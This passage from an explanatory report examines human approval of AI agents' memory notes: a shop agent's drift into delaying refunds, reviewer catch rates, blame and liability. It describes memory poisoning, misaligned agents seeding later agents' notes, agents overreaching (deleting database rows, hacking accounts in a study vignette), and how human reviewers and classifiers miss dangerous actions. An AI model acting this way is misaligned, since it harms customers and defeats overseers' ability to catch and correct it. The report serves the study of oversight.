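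The reviewer's best chances to object came on 9 February, 9 March and 23 March. A careful reviewer might have objected to any of these notes, but approving them wasn't obviously careless. Rejecting just one might not have prevented the outcome either. Without the 23 March note, the agent would still have had several reasons to prefer replacements, and consolidation might have produced much the same rule. The pattern is easy to see when all six notes are on one page, which is a reason to review the whole store from time to time.

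The agent that Shao and colleagues studied drifted the other way. In one test case, it gave a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. The direction of an agent's drift probably depends on the outcome its feedback rewards, and the shop's agent had feedback from a finance team as well as from customers. There is other evidence that harmless notes can combine badly. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites work on an attack called EvoBreak, in which individually benign experiences become harmful when an agent uses them together.

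Stewart, in *Ethical Non-Closure Under Agentification*, uses arithmetic to explain why checking each part can't guarantee that the whole complies. Suppose that a hiring process has three stages, and that a rule requires a protected group to pass at 80% or more of the majority's rate. If each stage just meets the rule, the group's overall rate is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51% of the majority's, so the process as a whole breaks the rule even though every stage complies. Notes in a memory store don't multiply like this, so the example doesn't show how likely the refund case is. That case better fits another of Stewart's conditions, which is that checking items one at a time is enough only if the checker can see everything that determines whether an item is acceptable. The reviewer needed to see the earlier notes to judge the note about finance, but they weren't on the screen.

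### What a drift score would miss

An automatic check might seem to be the answer. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose one as part of a design for safer memory, the Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework, or SSGM. It compares current memory with a trusted reference:

drift = 1 − sim(E(current memory), E(trusted reference))

Here E converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and sim is the cosine similarity between two such lists, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The ideal reference would be the truth, but in practice Lam and colleagues suggest using a permanent log of raw observations that the agent can't rewrite.

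The score suits cases where repeated summaries distort a fact. In the paper's example, a user says that they like mildly spicy food. One summary drops the word "mild", a later one says that the user loves very spicy food, and the agent then recommends ghost pepper wings. Comparing the memory with the user's original words could reveal the change. SSGM would also correct memory against the log at regular intervals. If each summary adds at most a small error ε, the total error after T summaries could grow to about T × ε. Correcting memory every N summaries would keep the total near N × ε, if the corrections work.

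The refund notes would probably get a low drift score because they agree with the log, where conversations showed that replacements earned better ratings and refunds took longer. The score measures whether memory is faithful to what happened, but the shop's problem was how faithful notes affected the agent's behaviour. SSGM's other safeguard rejects a new memory if it contradicts a protected fact. That wouldn't help either, because none of the six notes contradicts the rule that customers can have a refund within 30 days. Even the consolidated note only makes refunds a last resort.

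Lam and colleagues list goal drift as a separate problem, but their formula covers only changes of meaning, and they ran no experiments. They cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) for goal drift, but its figures come from simulated workflows, so they can't show how often real agents drift.

Measuring what the agent does would be more useful here. Menon and colleagues looked at where the money went, and the shop could likewise count the customers with a faulty product who asked for a refund in time and got one. But a fall in refunds isn't always bad. If setup help had fixed the customers' appliances, the agent would have learned something valuable. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists distinguishing legitimate learning from drift caused by an attacker as an open research question. The shop's case may be harder, since there was no attacker to look for.

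### Accumulation, planted content and misaligned agents

The refund goal built up from honest notes that happened to favour one outcome. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar process, in which an agent relies on biased sources until its memory no longer represents the world fairly. A reviewer has no single harmful entry to find, because the problem lies in the whole collection.

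An entrenched goal can also start with planted content. An agent may read a web page that an attacker has altered, save a summary of it, and act on the summary weeks later. The reviewer then has something specific to catch, at least in principle, and an attacker shares the blame. Planted content also seems to do damage much faster. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports tests in which it cut agents' safety scores to 19.3% of their starting level within five sessions. When memory grew without planted content, the scores rose slightly, to about 114%. This is evidence against the claim that memory makes agents less safe just by growing. Together with the results of Al-Tawaha and colleagues, it suggests that the danger depends on what the notes contain and how the agent searches them.

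Finally, an agent that is already misaligned may leave notes that lead later agents to pursue its aims, as Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*.

Before deciding what the reviewer should have noticed, an investigator needs to know which of these happened. Finding out depends on provenance, the record of which session, source or agent a memory came from. At the shop, provenance would trace the notes to six genuine messages, which would point to accumulation. But if consolidation had merged the notes without keeping their sources, a sentence from an attacker's web page could look just like one from the finance team.

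## How often do reviewers catch what they should reject?

An approval gate prevents harm only if the reviewer rejects the notes that would cause it. The catch rate is the share of harmful items that a reviewer rejects. No published study appears to have measured it for agent memory. Doing so would require planting harmful notes among ordinary ones and counting how many reviewers reject. Some researchers have watched people review memories, but without planting harmful ones. Others have planted harmful items among the commands and messages that agents ask people to approve.

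### People reviewing agent memory

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 132 people build two rental websites with a coding agent over four sessions. One group approved each note before the agent saved it to memory. A second group's agent saved notes automatically, and a third group shared a text file of notes with the agent. After each session, participants rated how closely each stored note matched what they had wanted the agent to keep. The average match was 88.0% with approval, 77.6% with automatic saving and 66.2% with the shared file.

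The people with an approval gate approved, edited or otherwise changed memories about 25 times each, compared with less than once in the other groups, and reported no more workload. But their system also showed which notes the agent was using and checked afterwards whether the agent had followed them, so approval alone may not explain the better match. A note can also match the reviewer's wishes and still do harm later, as the refund notes did.

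The people with the shared file could open and edit all of it, yet they had the least accurate idea of what the agent remembered. Zhang and colleagues also interviewed 12 developers about their usual habits, and 11 rarely inspected individual memories. One opened his agent's memory during the interview and found over a thousand lines. In a later week-long trial, another developer had a file of more than 2,000 lines, which was almost impossible to review in full.

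In *Semantic Commit*, a smaller, peer-reviewed study, Vaithilingam, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 12 people lists of 30 entries. One of the lists was a financial assistant's memory of its user. The participants had to add new facts and correct any older entries that conflicted with them. ChatGPT's Canvas editor failed to find any conflicts in 18 cases, and in nine of these the participant accepted the result without further checks. This is an example of automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's advice. Participants also used a tool that highlighted possible conflicts and made them settle each one, and nine of the 12 said it was better than Canvas at finding conflicts.

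*What should AI forget?* (2026) describes a study in which 15 people tried standing rules that keep sensitive conversations out of an assistant's memory. The alternative was to manage the memories afterwards, so neither version had an approval step.

### Anthropic's test of command approvals

The largest measurement of a catch rate comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor. They worked on code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester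 approved the command.

The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). An automatic classifier, a model that judges each action before the agent takes it, blocked 937 (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers rejected only six that the classifier allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Combining the testers' rejections with the classifier's would have raised the catch rate to only 89.6%.

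Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in the session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline looks like approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many routine approvals. But fatigue within the session can't be the main explanation for the low catch rate, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from their usual work, or been concentrating on the code. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may also have differed in other ways.

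Anthropic published the test to support a product change, so it had an interest in a result that made manual approval look weak. A week later, it made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, the classifier replaces most permission prompts. Anthropic gives no examples of the dangerous commands, and if they resembled those the classifier was built to block, the comparison favoured the classifier. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, which probably made them less careful than usual, although knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. With this many testers, chance would move the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. People may well do better in their own work, but they would have to do more than six times better to match the classifier.

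The classifier's 89% can vary too. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic's engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action, and that the classifier doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

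Some evidence also comes from real use. Anthropic used a model to grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. Of those in auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

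### What a 97% approval rate can tell us

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. This sounds like rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts are probably for safe commands that deserve approval. The approval rate depends on three things:

approval rate = 1 − [h × c + (1 − h) × f]

Here h is the share of items that are harmful, c is the catch rate, and f is the share of harmless items that the reviewer rejects, perhaps because a command is clumsy or no longer needed. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer rejects 2.9% of the harmless ones. A reviewer who catches every harmful prompt then approves 97.0% of all prompts, and one who catches none approves 97.1%. When harm is rare, the approval rate is therefore almost no evidence of the catch rate. The evidence of poor review is the 13.6% from the test, where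 the right answer was known.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts a task. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely, which is plausible. But a plan also gives users more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe one because they want the work done differently. A memory note is short and may interrupt other work, like a permission prompt, but it is written in ordinary language and concerns how the agent will work in future, like a plan.

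What users say and do about permission prompts is better evidence of inattention. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the prompts turned off. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to prevent this, since developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did it more often than those who didn't.

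Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) shows some of the consequences in 290 incident reports. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't tell the user enough. For example, a prompt to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

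### Studies in which reviewers did better

People without a software background did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, so quick review can work fairly well when the prompt describes the action in plain words.

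Some of their approvals may have been deliberate. 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, while only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Asking participants to review fewer actions didn't help, at least in such a short session. For another group, a model approved the safest actions and referred ten of the 18 to the participant, including all seven that went too far. These participants blocked 53.9% of the actions that went too far, slightly less than those who reviewed all 18.

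Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied a danger closer to the one memory poses, since most of their harmful requests looked harmless in isolation. In one example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file and later asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

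The 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt rejected 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log of the agent's actions rejected 67.5%. A third display connected the facts in the log into a statement of what the request would do, and people who saw it rejected 75.8%. With only 20 people per display, the difference between 67.5% and 75.8% could be due to chance. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt, 39 with the log and 33 with the connected version. People with more information also rejected more harmless requests, 14.2% with the connected version against 8.3% with the conventional prompt.

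Two differences probably explain much of the gap between these results and Anthropic's 13.6%. Participants in these studies only had to judge requests, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted while writing code. Harmful requests were also more common, at seven in 18 in one study and half in the other, while Anthropic's testers saw one per session, sometimes after dozens of safe ones. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Harmful notes should be rare at most approval gates, so the higher catch rates probably overstate how often reviewers would catch them in agent memory.

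### Are notes easier to judge than commands?

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, write that how well people catch a system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the people are of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. A memory reviewer has some advantages on the last two. Most notes are a sentence or two of plain language. The clinic's receptionist could understand a note about phone calls, but probably not a command that deletes a database. Some reviewers also took part in the conversation themselves, and if the gate queues notes for later, the reviewer can check them when nothing else needs attention. These advantages suggest a catch rate above 13.6% for plainly wrong notes, such as one telling an agent to send all future payments to an unfamiliar account.

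Dangerous notes are hard to detect because the danger often depends on later requests and on the other notes in the store. The clinic's receptionist, for example, would have had to foresee a prescription that did not arrive until September. The command in Anthropic's test, by contrast, was dangerous whenever anyone ran it. Hossain's volunteers had an easier job than someone reviewing notes, because the harmful act was about to happen and, in the better displays, the rule against it was on the screen. Even so, with the connected display they approved seven of the 30 requests that were unsafe only because of a chain of several earlier steps, the same number as with the log.

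Reviewers of memory also get little information from the store and little feedback on their decisions. According to *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), systems that let users see an agent's memory show its contents at one moment, but not what the agent discarded or whether it ever reinforced an entry. A person who approves a bad command may discover the mistake within minutes, but a bad note can take months to do harm. By then the reviewer has approved many more notes without being able to learn from the first mistake.

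Notes planted by an attacker may be worded to look normal. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people worked on realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that had been compromised. Three of the nine scenarios involved an attack on the agent's memory. Across all nine, only 8.6% of participants noticed anything wrong. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios because they trusted the agent's process and paid less attention to its output. Participants had no approval gate and little reason to expect an attack, so a reviewer whose job is to look for bad notes should do better. But Li and colleagues also found that security warnings often increased people's trust in the agent, apparently because people took the warnings as a sign of openness. A gate that displays "no conflicts found" beside each note could have a similar effect.

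A catch rate is hard to define for gradual drift. Of the six refund notes, only the last two clearly deserved rejection or further checks, but the other four helped produce the same bad rule. To test reviewers, people would first have to agree on which notes were harmful when the reviewer saw them. An automatic classifier that judged one note at a time would have the same difficulty, so its 89% can't be applied to memory either.

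### Reading a store rewritten from 100 sessions

A reviewer who has to approve a whole rewritten store may miss what they should reject because reading it takes too long. Suppose an agent has had 100 sessions, each of which left five notes of about 30 words, and consolidation has rewritten the notes without shortening the store. The new store has 500 notes and about 15,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary reading speed, reading it once takes about an hour, and reading the old version takes another.

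Judging the notes takes longer than reading them. Hossain's volunteers needed 33 seconds per decision with the connected display, so 500 decisions would take about four and a half hours. Looking for contradictions is even slower. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that checking one new item by hand against a few dozen entries could easily take ten minutes. At that rate, if consolidation had changed only 50 of the notes, checking them would take more than eight hours, and the list here is much longer. Checking the notes against the original conversations would mean reading 100 transcripts, which would take about 35 hours at 5,000 words each.

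A reviewer who accepts the new store after ten minutes could have read at most about a sixth of it. That might be reasonable if the reviewer chose the riskiest sixth, but the log would record approval of the whole store.

### Ten harmful notes among 10,000

An invented example shows how much the catch rate matters. A company's agents propose 10,000 memory writes a year, of which ten are harmful. One employee reviews them all, about 40 each working day. The table applies catch rates from the studies above. None of those rates was measured on memory writes, so the results are not forecasts.

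| Source of the catch rate | Catch rate | Harmful notes rejected | Harmful notes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| All of Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 45% | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Yan, approval of every action | 59.6% | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Hossain and colleagues, connected display | 75.8% | 7.6 | 2.4 |
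| Anthropic's classifier | 89% | 8.9 | 1.1 |

At a catch rate of 13.6%, eight or nine harmful notes enter the store each year with the employee's name on them. A classifier that catches 89% would let through about one.

High catch rates come with mistaken rejections. With the connected display, Hossain's volunteers rejected 14.2% of harmless requests. An employee who did the same would reject about 1,400 useful notes a year to stop seven or eight harmful ones. Reviewing all the notes at 33 seconds each would take about 92 hours, or more than two working weeks. After finding so few harmful notes in that time, the employee would probably start approving notes more quickly, and the catch rate would fall.

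Even an excellent reviewer would approve some harmful notes. If the employee matched the classifier's 89% and each catch were independent, the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.89¹⁰, or about 31%. In roughly two years out of three, the log would record the employee approving at least one note that did harm.

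## Whom do people blame when a reviewer signed off?

An employee who approves a note that later does harm may feel responsible for it, and other people may hold the employee responsible. Studies of AI and blame often merge the two, but a reviewer may feel no guilt over a note that everyone else blames them for, or feel guilty about one that nobody else would mention. Elish's moral crumple zone concerns blame from others. Reviewers' own sense of responsibility matters too, because people who think of a decision as their own may take more care over it.

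### How responsible overseers feel

In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second flights in which the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen then showed six possible actions, and the person had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. For some participants, an AI system had greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, which left four, two or one. The correct action was always among those left, except in the tenth flight, where every action led to a crash so that everyone would experience a failure. Afterwards, participants rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were for the crash.

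People who were permitted only one action felt less responsible than everyone else, while those with two felt about as responsible as those with four or six. The groups did not differ in how responsible they held the developer, so people with one action did not shift responsibility onto the company behind the system. People with one action also decided faster and more accurately, because the AI had in effect chosen for them. Limiting people to two or four actions did not improve accuracy.

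How responsible people felt did not reliably match how much control they had. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, but people who chose from several useless actions felt more responsible than people who were offered only one.

Rejecting a memory note usually works, because the agent doesn't save it. A reviewer who thinks a note is false therefore has two real options and should feel about as responsible as people with two actions did. Members of the one-action group could also only accept or reject, but rejecting the drone's only action left the drone in trouble, and Faas and colleagues call such an option a pseudo-choice. When a note is true but too broad, like the clinic's March note, the reviewer may also feel that there was no real choice. An edit button would provide one and probably make the reviewer feel more responsible. These are inferences from a game in which the drone crashed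 within seconds and nothing real was at stake.

### The same mistake from inside and outside

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, measured both kinds of judgement. Across four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a two-member team that processed bank loans. One member was a human employee, and the other was an AI system in some versions and a human colleague in others. An audit found the team at fault, for instance for discriminating against applicants, but nothing showed which member had made the mistake. Participants divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

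When participants imagined being the employee, they took more responsibility if their partner was an AI. The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d, were 0.24, 0.52 and 0.46. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of answers, and researchers usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When participants judged somebody else, the effect ranged from 0.40 to 0.71. It was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information.

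In the fourth experiment, participants whose partner was an AI gave themselves 56 points on average, while those judging another employee in the same position gave that employee 64. When the partner was human, the averages were 45 and 55. Outsiders were therefore harsher on the employee than participants were on themselves with either kind of partner, and having an AI partner increased the human's share in both groups' judgments.

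Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to people seeing the AI as less free to choose what it did. In the one experiment that measured this perception, it accounted for a little under half of the effect. They did not preregister the studies, and their scale only let participants divide responsibility between the AI and the employee. Any responsibility participants took from the AI therefore had to go to the employee, not to the bank or the developer.

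### When a person could have stepped in

Much of the older evidence comes from studies of automated cars. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car and a pedestrian died. One drove while the other monitored and could intervene. If the monitor wrongly took over and caused the crash, people blamed the monitor, whether human or machine. If the driver made a mistake and the monitor failed to correct it, people blamed the human more than the machine, whether the human was driving or monitoring.

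That difference was about 17 points out of 100 in the first two studies, with 786 and 382 participants, and 11 points in a study that presented the crash to 375 participants as a newspaper story. In a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, it was only 2.6 points. People also blamed the machine less when a human monitored it, as a reviewer does at an approval gate. In the first study, a machine driver and its maker received 68 points when a second machine did the monitoring but 57 when a human did.

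In *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024) found that people blame a human more when an autonomous system has a manual mode, even if the human had no time or ability to use it. Dinerstein (2024), in *The Illusion of Control*, describes one of their experiments, in which 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car that swerved into traffic. Half of them learned that the owner could have driven manually but had chosen not to. This half condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did. The results were similar for a surgical robot, an AI that read X-rays and one that invested a widow's savings. Participants still held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator.

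The strictness of oversight also seems to make little difference to how much outsiders blame a reviewer. *In the loop, out of sync* reports a study in which 260 people read about a hospital patient who died after an AI system wrongly gave them low priority. Participants rated the nurse's responsibility almost the same whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only had to intervene when necessary. Both ratings differed greatly from the rating for a nurse who had no part in the decision (d above 1.39). If this holds for memory, a deployer that gave reviewers a right to object to notes, instead of requiring them to approve every one, would reduce their work but do little to reduce the blame they receive.

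A second experiment, with 520 people, varied how well the hospital had designed its controls. When the design was poor, people assigned more responsibility to the IT staff who built the system and the board that commissioned it, but not measurably less to the nurse. Evidence against a developer may therefore increase the blame on the developer without reducing the blame on the reviewer.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found a result more favourable to the human. In their story, a user asks an AI to make money, and it hacks bank accounts to do so. When they added a developer who had skipped the security tests, participants' ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. The two results may differ because this user had only given an innocent instruction, while the nurse was there to oversee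 the system, which is closer to a reviewer's position.

How much people blame someone probably also depends on what that person knew. In *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024) compared harm caused by human drivers and soldiers with harm caused by autonomous cars and robot soldiers. When the humans were less involved, or were unaware of the programming that led to the harm, people shifted blame to manufacturers and technology executives. This happened whether participants rated each party's blame separately or divided a total among them. The finding suggests that people would blame a reviewer less if the reviewer's note later became part of a consolidated rule that the reviewer never saw.

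When assigning blame, people may also consider who made a decision and who only carried it out. In one experiment in *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants held the company that made the decisions about a faulty oil rig more responsible than the company that installed it. A button marked "approve" makes the reviewer look like the decision-maker, even though the agent chose which memory to propose and later how to use it.

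### Radiologists before mock jurors

The closest equivalent to a signed approval in this research is a radiologist's reading of a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. A radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case, and an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died in the other. One group of jurors heard nothing about AI, and four groups received different information about an AI system that had also examined the scan.

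Jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable when the AI had also missed the problem than when it had spotted it, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. They were also more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates.

In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, the team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working made a difference. The study had 282 people read one of two versions of a case in which a radiologist missed bleeding that the AI had correctly flagged. The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions. When the radiologist had looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

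A reviewer who approves a bad note from the agent is like a radiologist who misses the same bleed as the AI, and should be judged less harshly. But if an automatic classifier had flagged the note and the reviewer still approved it, the case would resemble the one judged more harshly. Adding warnings to an approval gate could therefore catch more bad notes but also increase the blame on a reviewer who overrides a correct warning. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI discourage radiologists from doing so, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result. A memory reviewer could similarly avoid blame by rejecting every flagged note, including the useful ones.

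Reading twice may not help the reviewer much. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody knows whether it reduces liability when the AI itself misses the abnormality. Someone who approves a bad note is usually in that position. A reviewer also can't judge a note before seeing it, though they could record an opinion before seeing the agent's reasons or a confidence score. The follow-up asked jurors only whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, so it can't show how they would have divided blame between the radiologist, the hospital and the AI's developer.

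### Blaming the AI itself

In the opinion article *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) write that people instinctively blame the AI when it causes harm. Social scientists have usually dismissed this as scapegoating that protects engineers and executives. Killoran and Park agree that an AI can't be morally responsible, but they think the blame is useful evidence of where a system failed.

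They distinguish three kinds of blame. Blame from ignorance, such as "I don't know how it works", indicates that the system is too opaque. Blame for diminished control, such as "I couldn't change what it decided", indicates that the system has taken authority away from people. Condemnation, such as "it should never allow that to happen", indicates that the system has broken a moral or safety norm. At the clinic, the patient might condemn an agent that renewed a prescription without a doctor, while the receptionist might complain that there was no way to narrow the note. These complaints would direct an investigator to different faults, and a finding of "reviewer error" would leave out both.

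Their main example also shows that attention can quickly return to reviewers. In 2023, families sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that an algorithm with a 90% error rate had wrongly denied care to elderly patients. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the coverage decisions.

People blame an AI more when it chooses the harmful action itself. Carro and Lagnado ran three versions of the bank-hacking story with about 160 people. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave the user 87 points of blame out of 100 and the AI 47. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, the AI received 74 and the user 50. The figures were almost identical when the AI also set its own goal. This last version is the closest to an agent with an entrenched goal, so people might well blame such an agent. But the user in the story, unlike a reviewer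 who signed off, had not approved anything along the way.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found people less willing to blame the AI. They asked 199 mock jurors to divide fault between the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. Of the 190 who passed a comprehension check in both of their cases, 36% assigned the AI some fault in at least one. One juror gave an AI 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", a reason that would not apply if the AI had needed approval before acting.

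Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgements that had blamed the AI (73%), some of its share went to the user, the victim or both, rather than all of it going to the deployer. Often the jurors had only scaled up everyone's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 judgements (27%) the user or victim received more than proportional scaling would have given them. One juror had first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Without the AI, the juror assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user, so the deployer's share fell even though the AI's 15% had to be reassigned.

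None of the people in these cases was a reviewer, so we can only guess how much blame a reviewer would get. Still, blame that people first place on an AI could shift to a reviewer once an institution has to choose among humans. People may also blame the human even when they blame the machine. In *Hazardous machinery*, people blamed "autonomous robots" for accidents more than they blamed "machines", but they blamed the humans responsible for safe operation about equally either way.

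### Late harm, a name in the log and many approvals

None of these experiments used agent memory, and nobody has tested whether approving memories shifts blame from the developer to the employee. The best-supported prediction is that people will blame the employee more and the developer less when the employee must approve an agent's notes than when the agent saves them automatically. Arnestad and colleagues found that pattern with manual modes in several settings.

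The effect of delay is untested, but it would probably reduce the reviewer's blame somewhat. A six-month gap between a note and an injury makes the injury look hard to foresee, and McManus and colleagues found that people shift blame upwards when the human was unaware of what led to the harm. But people who judge the receptionist in September already know what happened, and the receptionist could have rejected the note in March. Arnestad's team found that thoughts about what the human could have done are associated with greater blame.

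Naming the reviewer in a log entry would probably increase the blame they receive, because it changes "the clinic approved this" to "the receptionist approved this". This prediction is also untested, since the studies above always asked about a particular person and never compared named approvers with unnamed ones. Other details in the log could help the reviewer. Jurors changed their verdicts when they learned that a radiologist had read a scan twice, so they might also be more lenient towards a reviewer who had to clear 40 notes that day.

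The effect of many approvals is also untested, and it is the hardest to predict. If six employees had each approved one of the appliance shop's refund notes, each would probably receive less blame than a single reviewer would. If one employee had approved all six, people might consider each decision reasonable, or they might think the employee missed six chances to catch the problem.

### An experiment that could settle it

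The refund notes would make a good test, because they are all true and most were reasonable to approve. Participants would read the six notes and then learn that a customer had lost her refund. Eight versions of the story would combine three differences:

- The log names the reviewer, or records only that "a member of staff" approved the notes.
- The customer loses her refund a week after the last approval, or six months after it.
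- One reviewer approved all six notes, or six reviewers approved one each.

A ninth group would read that the agent had saved the notes automatically, although the same employee could have opened and deleted them. Comparing this group with the one that reads about a single named reviewer and late harm would show how the approval gate itself affects whom people blame.

Participants should rate blame for the reviewer, the shop's managers, the developer and the agent separately, and also divide 100 points among them, because the method can change the result. Joo, in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, studied how seeing a human-like mind in an AI affects blame. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that seeing such a mind reduced the company's blame only when participants had to divide a fixed total. A last question could remove the agent from the list, as Nguyen and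 colleagues did, to see who receives its share.

The study would need to be fairly large to show whether delay weakens the effect of a name in the log. That means comparing two differences across four groups (named or unnamed, early or late). For the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (2 × 2.8 ÷ d)²

people. If d is 0.3, slightly more than the smallest effect that Nyilasy and colleagues found, n is about 348. The four groups then need about 1,400 people, or 174 for each of the eight versions, and the ninth group brings the total to nearly 1,570. If naming the reviewer made no difference, the case for expecting a moral crumple zone at an approval gate would be much weaker.

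A companion study could measure what reviewers feel. Participants would review the agent's notes themselves, some with an edit button and some without, and learn weeks later what the agent had done with the notes. Researchers could then show the same records to working managers, who are more likely than online volunteers to have to decide what happens to a reviewer.

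## Who is legally liable when an approved memory causes harm?

No court appears to have decided a case about harm from an AI agent's memory, so liability depends on general rules about contracts, accidents and defective products. Killoran and Park apply product liability to developers, negligence to organisations that deploy AI, and contributory negligence (carelessness that contributed to one's own injury) to users. This is a useful starting point, but it omits contract, which gives the appliance shop's customer her best claim.

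### The lost refund

The customer asked for a refund in time, but the agent, following the rule merged from the six refund notes, put her off until the 30-day deadline had passed. To get her money back from the shop, she has to prove that the refund policy was part of the contract, that the heater was faulty, and that she would have returned it in time if the agent hadn't put her off. The shop would argue that she was late, but under American contract law, a party generally can't rely on a missed deadline if it caused the other side to miss it. Her copy of the chat should show that the shop's agent caused the delay.

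She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, because a seller owes what it promised either way. She also doesn't need to know that the agent has a memory, and the reviewer's approvals make no difference to this claim.

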